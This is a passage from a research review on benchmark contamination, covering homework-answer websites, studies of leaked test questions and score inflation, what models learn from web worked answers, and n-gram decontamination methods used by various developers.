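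They were more hopeful about blocking domains in general. Copies of HellaSwag questions were concentrated on a few sites, so an up-to-date blocklist could remove many of them. For MMLU, they chart the domains in an appendix, but in the text they do not discuss individual sites or give a combined share for answer sites.

Balepur and colleagues suggest that developers filter out websites connected with test preparation. This would cover more than a list of the original sources, but blocking all of Course Hero or Brainly would also remove millions of explanations unrelated to any benchmark. The filter would still miss the many small answer sites that turned up in the mathematics corpora unless someone kept updating its list of sites, which decontamination does not need.

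### Do models score higher on the questions that are online?

For each benchmark, Li and colleagues compared models' accuracy on the questions they had found online with accuracy on the rest. The largest gap was on C-Eval. Yi 6B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, answered 67.2 percent of the unfound questions correctly and 81.2 percent of those found with their answers, a difference of 14 points. The difference was almost 7 points for Qwen 7B and almost 4 for Baichuan2 7B.

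On MMLU there was little difference. The gap for Yi 6B was 0.7 points, and Mistral 7B did very slightly worse on the questions found with answers. Llama 2 70B, the largest of that family, scored about 3 points higher on them. The gap varied widely by subject. Llama 2 70B scored 13.5 points higher on the questions found with answers in the humanities, but about 4 points lower in the group Li and colleagues label "other".

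Larger models also tended to gain more, though not for every model and benchmark. On ARC, Llama 2 70B scored 11 points higher on the questions found online, while the 7B version scored 6 points higher. This could be because larger models memorize more.

Balepur and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on ten newer models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. On MMLU, average accuracy was 85 percent for the questions they had found online and 75 percent for the others. This gap is much larger than the one Li and colleagues found. The newer models may have trained on more copies of the questions, but the two studies also used different searches, so they differed in which MMLU questions they counted as online.

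MMLU was unusual among the 12 benchmarks that Balepur and colleagues tested. Models did better on the questions found online in only four benchmarks, and worse in the other eight, usually by a few points or less. For questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, accuracy was 74 percent on the found questions and 79 percent on the rest. Some of these groups were very small, such as the found questions from Social IQa, a test of social common sense, on which accuracy was 100 percent.

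Removing the questions found online also left the ranking of the ten models unchanged, and each model's average score across the benchmarks fell by 1.4 points or less. The unchanged ranking is reassuring for anyone who only wants to know which of these models scores best, but it doesn't show that the scores are accurate. Online copies that raised every model's score by a similar amount wouldn't change the ranking.

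Reddy and Karmakar calculated their "estimated performance gain" of 4 points on MMLU rather than measuring it. They multiplied average accuracy (0.74) by the share of questions found (13.8 percent) and then by 0.4, which gives 0.04 whether or not any model remembered anything.

### Why a gap doesn't prove that models remembered the answers

A model could score higher on questions that are posted online even if none of them were in its training data, because widely posted questions differ from others in ways that affect scores. An introductory accounting question may be on dozens of quiz sites because thousands of students take that course every year, while a question from a specialized graduate course may be on none. The model could do better on the accounting question because it is easier, or because ordinary textbooks and encyclopedias discuss the same fact many times.

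The results from Li and colleagues strongly suggest that the groups of questions differ in difficulty. Llama 2 70B correctly answered 68.8 percent of the MMLU questions not found online, 71.6 percent of those found with answers, and 56.7 percent of those found without answers. Reading questions without their answers is very unlikely to lower a model's accuracy on them by 12 points, so the questions in that group were probably harder to begin with.

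The matching rule may be one reason. The query consisted of the question and its answer, and a page had to contain about three quarters of it to count as a match. A page without the answer could match only if the question was much longer than the answer. Long questions often describe a medical case or a legal dispute, and may be harder than short ones. If so, the method sorted the questions partly by difficulty.

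The C-Eval results are more convincing because they include models that trained mainly on English. If the found questions were simply easier, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B should have done better on them too. Llama scored 2 points higher on the found questions and Mistral 1 point lower, while Yi scored 14 points higher. Recall is therefore a plausible explanation for much of Yi's advantage, but the comparison doesn't prove it. Llama scored only 31 percent on the unfound questions, when guessing among four options would give 25 percent, and a model that can barely parse the questions won't benefit much from easier ones. The found questions may also cover standard school material that a model trained on Chinese text would learn even without seeing those questions.

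Comparisons like these can also underestimate the effect. The group with no copies found includes questions whose copies the search missed, such as reworded versions or copies in private data. If models have memorized those answers too, the gap between the groups will be too small.

### Inserting test questions on purpose

Researchers can avoid the problem of easier questions by choosing which questions a model sees. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* by training models from scratch. They combined questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, and divided them into groups with the same mix. They kept one group of 10,000 questions out of the training data and inserted the other questions at random positions, between 4 and 144 times each, in the same form they later used for testing. Since the groups were alike,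 a difference in accuracy between them should come from the inserted copies.

They first had to remove near-duplicates. All the benchmarks they used contained pairs of nearly identical questions, or questions whose text gave away the answer to another. Otherwise, copies of one question could have helped the models answer questions in the untouched group.

The models had between 124 million and 1.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. In one experiment, the amount of training text grew in proportion to the model's size, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call this ratio "Chinchilla", after the model whose developers recommended it. The accuracies were as follows:

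| Parameters | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

With 144 copies, even the smallest model answered nearly every question correctly. Four copies raised scores by 6 points for the smallest model and almost 16 for the two largest. In preliminary tests, a single copy usually added only one or two points, too few to distinguish from chance. Bordt and colleagues estimate from the four-copy result that one copy could add up to 3 points.

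Very little text is needed to raise scores. For the 774-million-parameter model, one copy of 10,000 questions comes to about half a million tokens, or 0.003 percent of the training data. That is less than the best-known answer-selling sites probably contribute to a general web corpus. The effect of these sites may therefore not be small, even if their share of the training data is. The effect depends on whether their pages contain the test questions and how often they repeat them.

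The effect of these copies also depends heavily on how much other text the model is trained on. Bordt and colleagues trained their smallest model on different amounts of text, with 12 copies of some questions spread through each. The copies raised accuracy by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount but made no detectable difference at 15 times that amount. Many recent models are trained in this higher range, including Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount.

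### How models forget the copies

To see why the effect disappeared, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the copies during one early stretch of training and then continued with clean text. The models' advantage on the inserted questions peaked and then declined. It was gone after further training on five times the Chinchilla amount of text, even for questions the models had seen 144 times.

Forgetting the test questions required training on new text. When the researchers instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, part of the advantage remained. Copies of the questions spread evenly through training had a stronger effect than copies bunched near the beginning or the end.

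Popular homework questions are a particular concern because they may appear on many sites and in many yearly crawls. Developers usually mix their data before training, so any copies that survive deduplication are spread out through training. Similar spacing improved the models' recall in these experiments.

Bordt and colleagues also tested a larger model, OLMo-7B, whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They added the questions from four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained version, four times each, and accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. They then continued ordinary training for 13 percent of the time remaining, and 87 percent of the gain disappeared. The difference was no longer significant on Winogrande and ARC-Easy, and about 2 points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA.

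Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a routine step in training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. If the learning rate is γ and the decay setting is λ, each update multiplies the existing parameters by (1 − γλ). What the model learned at an early update shrinks by the product of all the later factors:

(1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × ... × (1 − γₙλ)

For example, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, each update keeps 99.997 percent of the contribution from earlier training. After 100,000 updates, only about 5 percent of the early contribution is left. In the experiments, the effect of training on the questions faded even faster than this formula predicts.

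Bordt and colleagues applied the formula to larger training runs that were too expensive for them to repeat. They estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the data from the first 40 percent of its training, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10 percent. They based these estimates on the training settings and did not test whether the models remember particular questions. The estimates also give little reason to think that models forget copies seen later in training. Questions in fine-tuning data are a particular concern because fine-tuning comes after pretraining, and there may be little later text to make the model forget them.

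Another limit of the experiments is that the models trained from scratch were tiny by current standards. Larger models gained more from repeated copies when the amount of training text stayed the same. With 7 billion tokens of text, four copies added 5 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. The test also measured only which of several possible answers a model rated most likely. The models did not have to work through a problem, so the results are little guide to what a model gains from a page with a full worked answer.

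Bordt and colleagues cite two other insertion studies. Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that putting benchmark questions into pretraining data can raise scores on those questions, and Kocyigit and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments for machine translation.

### How much this can raise a benchmark score

Even a large gain on the leaked questions has a limited effect on the total score if most questions have not leaked. Suppose a model has seen 24 percent of a benchmark's questions with their answers. It gets 74 percent of those right and 60 percent of the others. Its score is

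0.24 × 74 + 0.76 × 60 = 63.4 percent.

If the model would have answered 60 percent of the leaked questions correctly without having seen them before, its true score is 60 percent and the inflation is 3.4 points. In general, the inflation equals the share of questions seen multiplied by the gain on those questions.

The example combines the share of MMLU questions that Li and colleagues found online with answers and the gap they measured for Yi 6B on C-Eval. Their results for MMLU itself imply a much smaller effect. Llama 2 70B's 3-point gap on 24 percent of the questions raises its overall score by about 0.8 points. The figures from Balepur and colleagues imply a larger effect of 4.5 points, based on a 10-point gap on 45 percent of the questions.

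These calculations assume that the whole gap comes from having seen the questions. If the leaked questions in the example were also easier, and the model would have got 67 percent of them right without having seen them, its true score would be 61.7 percent and the inflation only 1.7 points. Undetected copies make the estimated inflation too low, because they raise accuracy on the questions assumed to be clean.

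Having seen test questions in training can raise a model's score less if the model already does well on the test. If it would otherwise answer 95 percent of the questions correctly, having seen 24 percent of them can add at most 0.24 × 5 = 1.2 points. On a hard benchmark where it would otherwise score 20 percent, the same share could add as much as 0.24 × 80 ≈ 19 points. Leaked questions can therefore distort scores most on the difficult tests that developers use to show progress in reasoning.

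## What do models learn from worked answers?

Models learn more than just final results from worked answers. When researchers trained a small model on ten million question-and-answer pairs, most of them from education websites, its score on school mathematics nearly doubled. Leaked test questions are very unlikely to account for a gain that large. Part of the gain came from learning to write out steps, as well as from mathematical skill. Larger language models had written many of the steps in the training data, because the original pages for those questions gave only an answer.

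The most relevant experiments group homework-answer sites with forums and other education sites, and the rest use simple arithmetic or artificial problems. None measures the effect of Chegg or Course Hero alone.

### An answer, a template or a procedure

A model trained on the worked answer to the pipe question could store "2 hours" along with the wording of the question. It could learn a template for pipe questions: turn each time into a fraction, add the fractions and flip the result. Or it could learn the procedure behind the template, which is to add rates of work and subtract the rate of anything working in the opposite direction.

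The original question can't distinguish them, but changed questions can:

| Question | Stored answer | Template | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipes that take 6 and 3 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Pipes that take 10 and 15 hours | 2 hours (wrong) | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Pipes that take 6 and 3 hours, plus a drain that empties the tank in 4 | 2 hours (wrong) | 1 hour 20 minutes (wrong) | 4 hours |

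If two pipes fill 1/6 and 1/3 of a tank per hour and a drain removes 1/4, the tank fills at 1/6 + 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/4 per hour, which takes 4 hours. A model that adds all three fractions gets 3/4 per hour, or 80 minutes. The same procedure for combining rates should also work for a question about two painters painting a room together.

A model may have learned a procedure and still make arithmetic mistakes, and a model that has learned enough templates is hard to distinguish from one that has learned the procedure. Some researchers test models on altered questions, while others search the training data for the answers.

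### Common numbers and rare numbers

A procedure for multiplication should work about equally well for any two numbers of similar size. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with public training data. They asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, and counted how often each number appeared in the training data. GPT-J was more than 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying 24 than when multiplying 23.

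They summarized the effect as a performance gap:

gap = accuracy for the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy for the least frequent 10%

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9 percent of the multiplications right, and the gap was 77.6 points. It got 88.2 percent of the additions right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and with 16 examples in the prompt, GPT-J got every conversion right, so there was no gap.

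A model that had memorized products would show this pattern, getting common problems right and rarer ones wrong. But frequency and difficulty are hard to separate here. Round numbers like 10 and 50 are common in text and also easy to multiply. Even comparing 24 with 23 is not perfectly fair, since 24 breaks into small factors and 23 is prime. Razeghi and colleagues say that they are not making a causal claim and that other influences may contribute.

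GPT-J is also far weaker than current models, so the size of its gap is weak evidence of the size of theirs. The decades result at least suggests that the same model can apply an easy rule and still depend on familiar cases for a harder one.

### Tracing a solution back to the training data

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated which training documents had made a model's solutions more likely. They gave 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions to each of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The reasoning questions involved solving simple equations, finding the slope of a line through two points, and doing two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7.

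The exact way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, train the model again and compare. That is hopelessly expensive for the 5 million documents in their sample, so they used an approximation called an influence function:

influence ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

Here ∇L describes how training on the document pushes each of the model's parameters, and ∇f how the likelihood of the solution depends on each parameter. H describes the curvature of the training loss, which affects how far a push moves the parameters. A high score means the document probably made the solution more likely. As a check, the researchers removed high-scoring documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained the 7B model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

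For factual questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55 percent of the time with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero. Answers missing from the sample don't fully explain these low figures. In part of the sample alone, the researchers found documents containing steps from 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but those documents were not among the most influential.

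The influential documents tended to show a method instead. For 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and all 20 with the larger one, the top 100 documents included code or mathematics for calculating a slope. One of these documents is a multiple-choice question asking for the slope formula, followed by "Correct answer: (C)". Answer sites publish items like this, although Ruis and colleagues don't say which website it came from.

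Stack Exchange pages were ten times as common among the most influential documents as in the training data overall. They were also over-represented among the documents that made correct solutions less likely, so the site seems to affect reasoning strongly but not always for the better.

Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence other slope questions with different numbers, but this pattern didn't extend to other types of problem. This is good evidence that the models weren't recalling stored answers, but what the researchers call procedural knowledge could be just a template for slope questions. The experiment can't show whether the models could adapt the method to an unfamiliar problem.

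The study by Ruis and colleagues also used only 2.5 billion tokens of the training data, so it could have missed a few rare but very influential documents. They think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. Their use of arbitrary sums is a more serious limit for studying contamination, because a famous exam question may be on dozens of websites. They accept that a model can memorize answers it sees often enough.

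### Ten million pairs from the web

In *MAmmoTH2*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) collected questions and answers from Common Crawl to find out how much models gain from such pages. They used the collection to fine-tune several models, that is, to train them further on chosen examples.

TIGER AI Lab started with 100,000 exam problems from educational websites. Its project page names stemez.com, khanacademy.org and "homeworkstudy.com". The last is probably homework.study.com, the part of Study.com that publishes homework answers. If so, the researchers defined what they were looking for partly with examples from a site that sells answers.

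They trained a small classifier to distinguish these problems from random web pages, then ran it over Common Crawl. They used GPT-3.5 to pick out the websites most likely to contain questions and answers, and retrained the classifier on pages from those sites. After searching again and checking the websites with GPT-4, they had 18 million pages.

Only 30 percent of the pages contained usable questions with answers. A language model copied out about 5 million pairs. Many of the answers had no explanation, so two larger models, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 72B, rewrote the pairs and added the missing steps. The result was WebInstruct, a collection of 10 million pairs with about 5 billion tokens. The number of pairs probably doubled because two models rewrote them.

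About 87 percent of the pairs came from exam-style pages on education sites and 13 percent from forums. Mathematics made up 68 percent.

The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on WebInstruct. Its score on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition-style problems, rose from 11.2 to 36.7 percent. Its GSM8K score rose from 36.2 to 68.4 percent, and its average gain across seven reasoning benchmarks was 14 points. A stronger model, Mixtral 8x7B, gained almost 11 points on MATH but only 1 on GSM8K, where it already scored 74.4 percent.

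### Forums, education sites and other subjects

Yue and colleagues also trained separate copies of Mistral 7B on parts of the collection:

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU science and mathematics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 47.4% | 15.7% | 51.4% |
| Forums | 51.0% | 24.0% | 54.7% |
| Education sites | 58.0% | 24.8% | 54.3% |
| Mathematics | 52.9% | 27.3% | 51.6% |
| Science | 54.4% | 23.7% | 58.9% |
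| Other subjects | 59.4% | 20.8% | 55.3% |

They conclude that education sites were consistently better than forums, but only the 7-point lead on GSM8K is large. On MATH the difference was less than a point, and on the MMLU questions forums were slightly ahead.

The strangest result is in the bottom row, where the model did best on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after training on subjects other than mathematics and science. Business questions may have helped, since they often involve prices and percentages. But much of the gain may come from practice at reading a question, writing out steps and giving a clear final answer, which almost any subject can provide.

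The mathematics pairs raised scores on MATH by 11.6 points, and the pairs from other subjects raised them by 5.1. As a crude estimate, a little under half of the 11.6-point gain did not require mathematics pairs.

### How much of the gain is skill?

Leaked test questions can explain only part of the improvement. Before training, the team deleted every page that shared ten consecutive words with a question or answer in the benchmarks. Some reworded copies probably remained, but the overlap would have to be enormous to explain the whole improvement.

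Suppose that Mistral 7B learned nothing except the answers to leaked questions, and then got every one of those right. Its original score on GSM8K was 36.2 percent, so each leaked question would add 0.638 of a correct answer on average. To gain 32.2 points, the model would need to have seen

32.2 ÷ 63.8 ≈ 50 percent of the test.

For MATH, the share would be about 29 percent. Exact matching found fewer than 1 percent of GSM8K questions and about 3 percent of a MATH subset in a large web corpus. Even if reworded copies were several times as common as exact ones, they would fall far short of these shares.

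On MMLU, by contrast, leaked answers could explain Mistral 7B's gain of 12.3 points on the science and mathematics questions if the model had seen about 25 percent of those questions. That is possible, since searches have found 14 to 45 percent of MMLU online. But the ten-word filter should have removed the close copies, so leaks could explain the gain only if many reworded copies remained.

Part of the GSM8K gain may come from how the researchers measured the starting point. The original Mistral 7B scores 36.2 percent in their main results but 47.4 percent in their comparison of websites and subjects, and using the higher score would reduce the gain from 32 points to 21. They don't explain the difference, but the main results use published scores where possible, so the prompts or scoring rules may have differed.

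Format matters in training too. The model learned more when the team trained it to answer the questions in the pairs than when they trained it on the same pairs as ordinary text. An early attempt to train on the raw pages had brought only small gains.

The models that rewrote the pages, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 72B, are much larger than Mistral 7B, and they wrote the solution whenever a page gave only an answer. Mistral 7B may therefore have learned many of its methods from those two models and not from the people who wrote the pages. Yue and colleagues stress that they did not use GPT-4 to write solutions, but that doesn't separate the value of the web pages from the value of the rewriting. To separate them, they would need a comparison in which the same two models solved the same questions without seeing the posted answers.

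Leaked copies cannot plausibly explain the gains on school and competition mathematics, so the model learned something it could use on new questions. It is still unclear how much of this was templates and how much was procedures.

### Using the answers only for marking

*General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later used WebInstruct in a way that doesn't need the human-written steps. The team traced the pairs back to their original web pages and collected the questions and answers again. They dropped questions without a clear human-written answer, and noted that many websites show answers only to members or after "complex interaction". This is direct evidence that a question can enter a training set from a page that hides its answer, although they don't name the websites or count the questions lost.

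The team then used Google's Gemini models to select about 1 million questions with short answers that a program could check. It removed easier mathematics questions and other unsuitable ones, which left about 230,000.

They used these questions for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the attempts that earn a reward. A small model compared each final answer with the posted one and rewarded a match. The model being trained had to find its own steps to the answer.

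Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, improved from 47.7 to 58.9 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 26.7 to 34.2 percent on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark. SuperGPQA's developers had checked that its questions could not be found on Google, so the gain on that benchmark probably did not come from simple copies of the questions on the web.

Ma and colleagues also trained models on only the mathematics questions. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 53.9 percent on mathematics after training on the full mix and 48.6 percent after training on mathematics alone. The 7B model scored 0.6 points higher with mathematics alone. The larger model's gain from the full mix may mean that practice in physics or finance can carry over to mathematics, but it could also come from the greater number of questions in the mix.

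A site that sells answers is useful to a developer who trains this way even if its explanations are poor, because the training requires only correct final answers.

### What reinforcement learning does with earlier examples

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that a model already produces at least sometimes, so worked answers in pretraining may matter long after the model has forgotten the specific questions.

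In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on mathematical web pages, code and millions of machine-written solutions. Some solutions were short computer programs in one of two styles, and others were in ordinary sentences. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on GSM8K's training questions. The models quickly settled on a single format, and most of the accuracy gain came at the same time.

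Models usually settled on the most accurate answer format, but repeating a collection in the training data could change that. When the training mix contained four copies of a collection called OpenMathInstruct1, the model at first used that collection's format for 62 percent of its solutions, but soon switched to a more accurate one. With eight copies, it settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format and its accuracy fell. Format also varied with model size: models with 150 million parameters mostly answered with simple programs, while those with 1 billion tended to answer in ordinary sentences.

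If the same thing happens with web pages, a model could default to a popular way of writing homework solutions simply because its training data contains so many copies of it. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this, because their solutions were all synthetic and the questions came from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH.

Models don't always settle on one style. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that had learned two ways of reasoning, each suited to a different type of problem. After reinforcement learning, they used each method in proportion to the problems it suited, with near-perfect accuracy. Training had taught the models which problems called for which method, but an observer who looked only at how often each method appeared might think training had favored one for its own sake.

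The best evidence that a procedure carries over to new settings comes from Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They generated word problems from diagrams of the calculations and put the same calculations in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, so they could control exactly what a small model was trained on. They counted a solution as correct only if both the steps and the answer were right.

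In one experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 20 calculations in one setting, but only the simplest, two-calculation problems in another. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. The model failed to transfer its skills to the second setting when that setting made up none or only 0.1 percent of the pretraining data. With 1 percent, it learned to solve even problems with 20 calculations there. It had already seen long solutions in the first setting, and a few short examples from the second were enough for it to apply what it had learned.

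This result suggests that a small amount of text on an unfamiliar subject can be enough if the model has already learned the underlying method elsewhere. The 1 percent figure doesn't establish a threshold for web data, because these models had only 100 million parameters and were trained only on artificial problems.

Zhang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning did less for problems that pretraining had already covered well. The models solved more of them on the first attempt, but no more when they had 128 attempts at each, so they had become more reliable at problems they could already solve. Their ability improved on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining.

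### Worked answers between pretraining and reinforcement learning

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, in which they continue pretraining on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when one tenth of that text is questions with answers. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 20 billion tokens.

Short worked answers, which look most like those on homework sites, did not improve scores after reinforcement learning compared with mathematical web pages alone. Long solutions, which may include checking and correcting mistakes, raised scores significantly but made training unstable. The short answers became useful when the researchers added ordinary instructions and responses, at about 1 percent of the mix, so their value depended partly on whether the model had also learned to follow instructions.

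The choice of web pages mattered too. FineMath, the family of mathematics corpora in which Chegg and Course Hero pages appear, brought only a marginal gain after reinforcement learning, while a cleaner corpus brought a large one. Models trained on the FineMath selection often gave an empty final answer and then repeated the word "Solution" until they reached the length limit. Llama also fell into repetition without any mid-training, so the corpus may have left an existing problem uncorrected rather than caused it, although "Solution" is a common heading on answer pages.

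Two experiments support training models on more reasoning than the original text contains. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that models generally did better after reinforcement learning if they had first trained on several different solutions to each GSM8K question. Answer sites often provide only one solution, or many copies of the same one. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), adding written reasoning to the training text worked better than using the raw text, and the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning.

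Developers can now generate these extra solutions in huge quantities. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), about 80 percent of the model's 1.15 trillion tokens of mid-training data was synthetic. In a mix like that, homework pages may supply some of the original questions while other models write most of the solutions.

### When the posted answer is wrong

Rewriting a page with a language model can repair a poor answer but can also make a wrong one more persuasive. One WebInstruct question asks for the two main ways to classify minerals. The posted answer lists four properties, and the rewritten version sensibly groups them into physical and chemical properties.

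Another question asks which of four remarks is not biased language. The posted answer is "I think I've been gypped", even though many people consider "gypped" a slur against Roma people. The rewriting model kept that answer and added the justification that the phrase doesn't target a group by race. Yue and colleagues present this as a good example of rewriting because the new version includes a rationale. Fine-tuning on it would train a model to argue for what is probably a wrong answer.

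Human reviewers also checked a random sample of 50 rewritten pairs. Rewriting had improved 78 percent of them and introduced false content in 10 percent. That 10 percent is only five pairs, so the true rate could easily be as low as 3 percent or as high as 22 percent. It also covers only errors introduced by rewriting, not errors already on the websites. To find an error rate for Chegg, Brainly or Study.com, experts would have to mark a random sample of each site's answers in each subject, since a site could be reliable in algebra and poor in history.

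Ma and colleagues removed some of the bad answers by having a Gemini model solve each question eight times and dropping the question if none of its answers matched the posted one. This would catch many wrong answers, along with some questions that were merely hard. An error could still survive if Gemini sometimes made the same mistake. Suppose a page gives 4.5 hours as the time for the two pipes, and one of Gemini's eight attempts also averages the two times. The question would stay in the collection, and reinforcement learning would reward the wrong method.

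Models probably reproduce some posted errors word for word. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, small models memorized test questions after training on enough copies of them, and a model could memorize a wrong answer in the same way. The risk should be greatest for wrong answers that many websites have copied from one another.

Researchers could test this by finding questions with a wrong answer posted online, then checking whether models give that answer more often than other wrong ones. They would have to exclude errors that people commonly make. A model that answers "4.5 hours" to the pipe question may have memorized the answer from a bad page, or it may have averaged the two times itself, as whoever wrote the page did.

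## Does decontamination remove the problem?

Decontamination removes most word-for-word copies of test questions, but the usual methods leave nearly all reworded and translated copies in the training data. Newer methods that compare meaning find many more of these copies. Developers who use them must decide how closely a practice problem may resemble a test question before it counts as a copy, and researchers disagree about that.

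The studies below concern leaked questions of every kind. None of them counts pages from homework-answer sites separately.

### How text matching works

The standard method looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens:

1. Normalise the benchmark questions and the training text, for example by removing capital letters and punctuation, so that trivial differences don't hide a match.
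2. Split each question into all its runs of n words.
3. Put the runs in an index that lists the questions containing each one.
4. Go through every training document and look up its runs in the index.
5. Score the overlap and compare the score with a threshold.
6. Delete the document, or only the matching passage, if the score is high enough.

Comparing every document with every question would take far too long, but looking up a run of words in an index takes about the same time no matter how many questions the index covers.

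Normalising text before matching is difficult because formulas and some scripts need special treatment. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), on a model for mathematical proofs, describes a step that standardises mathematical notation. For the Arabic models in *Jais 3* (2026), the developers merged variant forms of the same letters.

Suppose the pipe question is in a benchmark: "If one pipe fills an empty tank in 6 hours and another fills it in 3, how long do the two take together?" It has 23 words, so it has 23 − 8 + 1 = 16 runs of eight words. A verbatim copy on Brainly would match all 16. Here is how other texts fare if one shared run is enough for a match:

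| Training text | Longest shared run | n = 5 | n = 8 | n = 13 |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | 23 words | Match | Match | Match |
| Same question with "a second" for "another" | 11 words | Match | Match | No match |
| "If Ana paints a room in 5 hours and Ben paints it in 4, how long do the two take together?" | 7 words | Match | No match | No match |
| "One tap can fill a pool in 6 hours and a second tap needs 3. With both taps open, when will the pool be full?" | 4 words | No match | No match | No match |
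| French translation | 1 word | No match | No match | No match |

A small n catches lightly edited copies but also flags the question about Ana and Ben's room, which is a different question with a different answer. A large n avoids that false match but can miss a copy with even a small edit. Every run of 13 words in the pipe question includes the word "another", so replacing that one word leaves no 13-word match.

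An n-gram filter would not catch the reworded problem about taps and a pool at any sensible value of n. The longest run of words it shares with the original is "in 6 hours and", and a filter that matched on those four words would also flag unrelated pages, such as ones about train journeys.

False alarms are common in real corpora. *CIDR* (2026) deleted any file from its source-code collection that shared 13 consecutive tokens with a benchmark solution. This removed 907 files, 380 of them because of one generic way of splitting a list. *Jais 3* found false matches caused by scripture, which both benchmarks and ordinary documents quote. One such item matched 11,485 documents, and *Jais 3* excluded such matches before deleting anything. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that matching removed 17 percent of one multilingual fine-tuning set, mostly because of false alarms.

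Some developers add a second condition. In *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), a training item normally counts as a match only if it shares at least half of a question's 13-word runs, and runs found in more than 20 training items count as templates. *MeditronFO* (2026), on medical models, describes flagging any shared run of eight tokens and then aligning the two texts to discard accidental overlaps. These rules reduce false alarms, but they can't find a copy that the first search missed.

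### An open project's figures

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes this process in unusual detail. The paper covers six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, four of which share a pretraining corpus of 22 trillion tokens.

The K2 team used a matching tool from the Allen Institute for AI but raised n, the length of the runs it searches for, from the default of 5 to 8. When the tool finds a shared run, it extends the match token by token. Rare runs add more to the score than common ones, and short questions have to match more closely than long ones. The team deleted every document that scored 0.85 or higher.

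The tool also scores the question and answer separately, so a page that copies only the question gets a lower score than one that copies both. If a paywall kept the solution out of a saved Chegg page, the page might not be removed even if it contained a perfect copy of the question, though a question without its solution is probably less harmful than one with it.

In the worst-affected dataset, 0.026 percent of documents matched. In 35 of the 37 datasets with any match, the rate was 0.01 percent or lower. Even so, the team's main count covers 88,625 deleted documents with 197,149 matches. Of those matches, 84.6 percent were with MMLU or its harder version, MMLU-Pro.

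The deleted documents include 66,296 that matched MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 test questions. The team doesn't report how many different questions those documents contained, so a low share of documents is compatible with the earlier estimate that a quarter to a half of MMLU is online.

The team searched for questions from 208 benchmarks but deleted matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. Anyone who tests these models on one of the other benchmarks can't assume the training data is clean.

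The K2 team also states that its search misses paraphrased and translated questions. That could matter a great deal, because its pretraining data includes roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens, some of them rewritten from existing sources. A language model rewriting a page can turn a verbatim copy of a test question into a paraphrase that the search can't find.

Translation creates the same problem. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a corpus of web text translated into 36 languages. For a controlled experiment, its developers removed test questions from the English documents before translating them. But they released the full corpus without decontamination, and anyone who searches it for English test questions will miss the translated copies.

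### What the leading laboratories disclose

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, compared the methods that developers had published up to late 2025. These are some of them:

| Model | Disclosed method |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Runs of 13 |
| GPT-4 | Shared strings of 50 characters |
| Qwen 2.5-Math | Runs of 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Runs of 10 |
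| Olmo 3 | Runs of 13, followed by further checks on any matches |
| Gemini 2.5 | Shared runs, plus an unspecified check of meaning |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Exact text, shared strings and runs of 20 |

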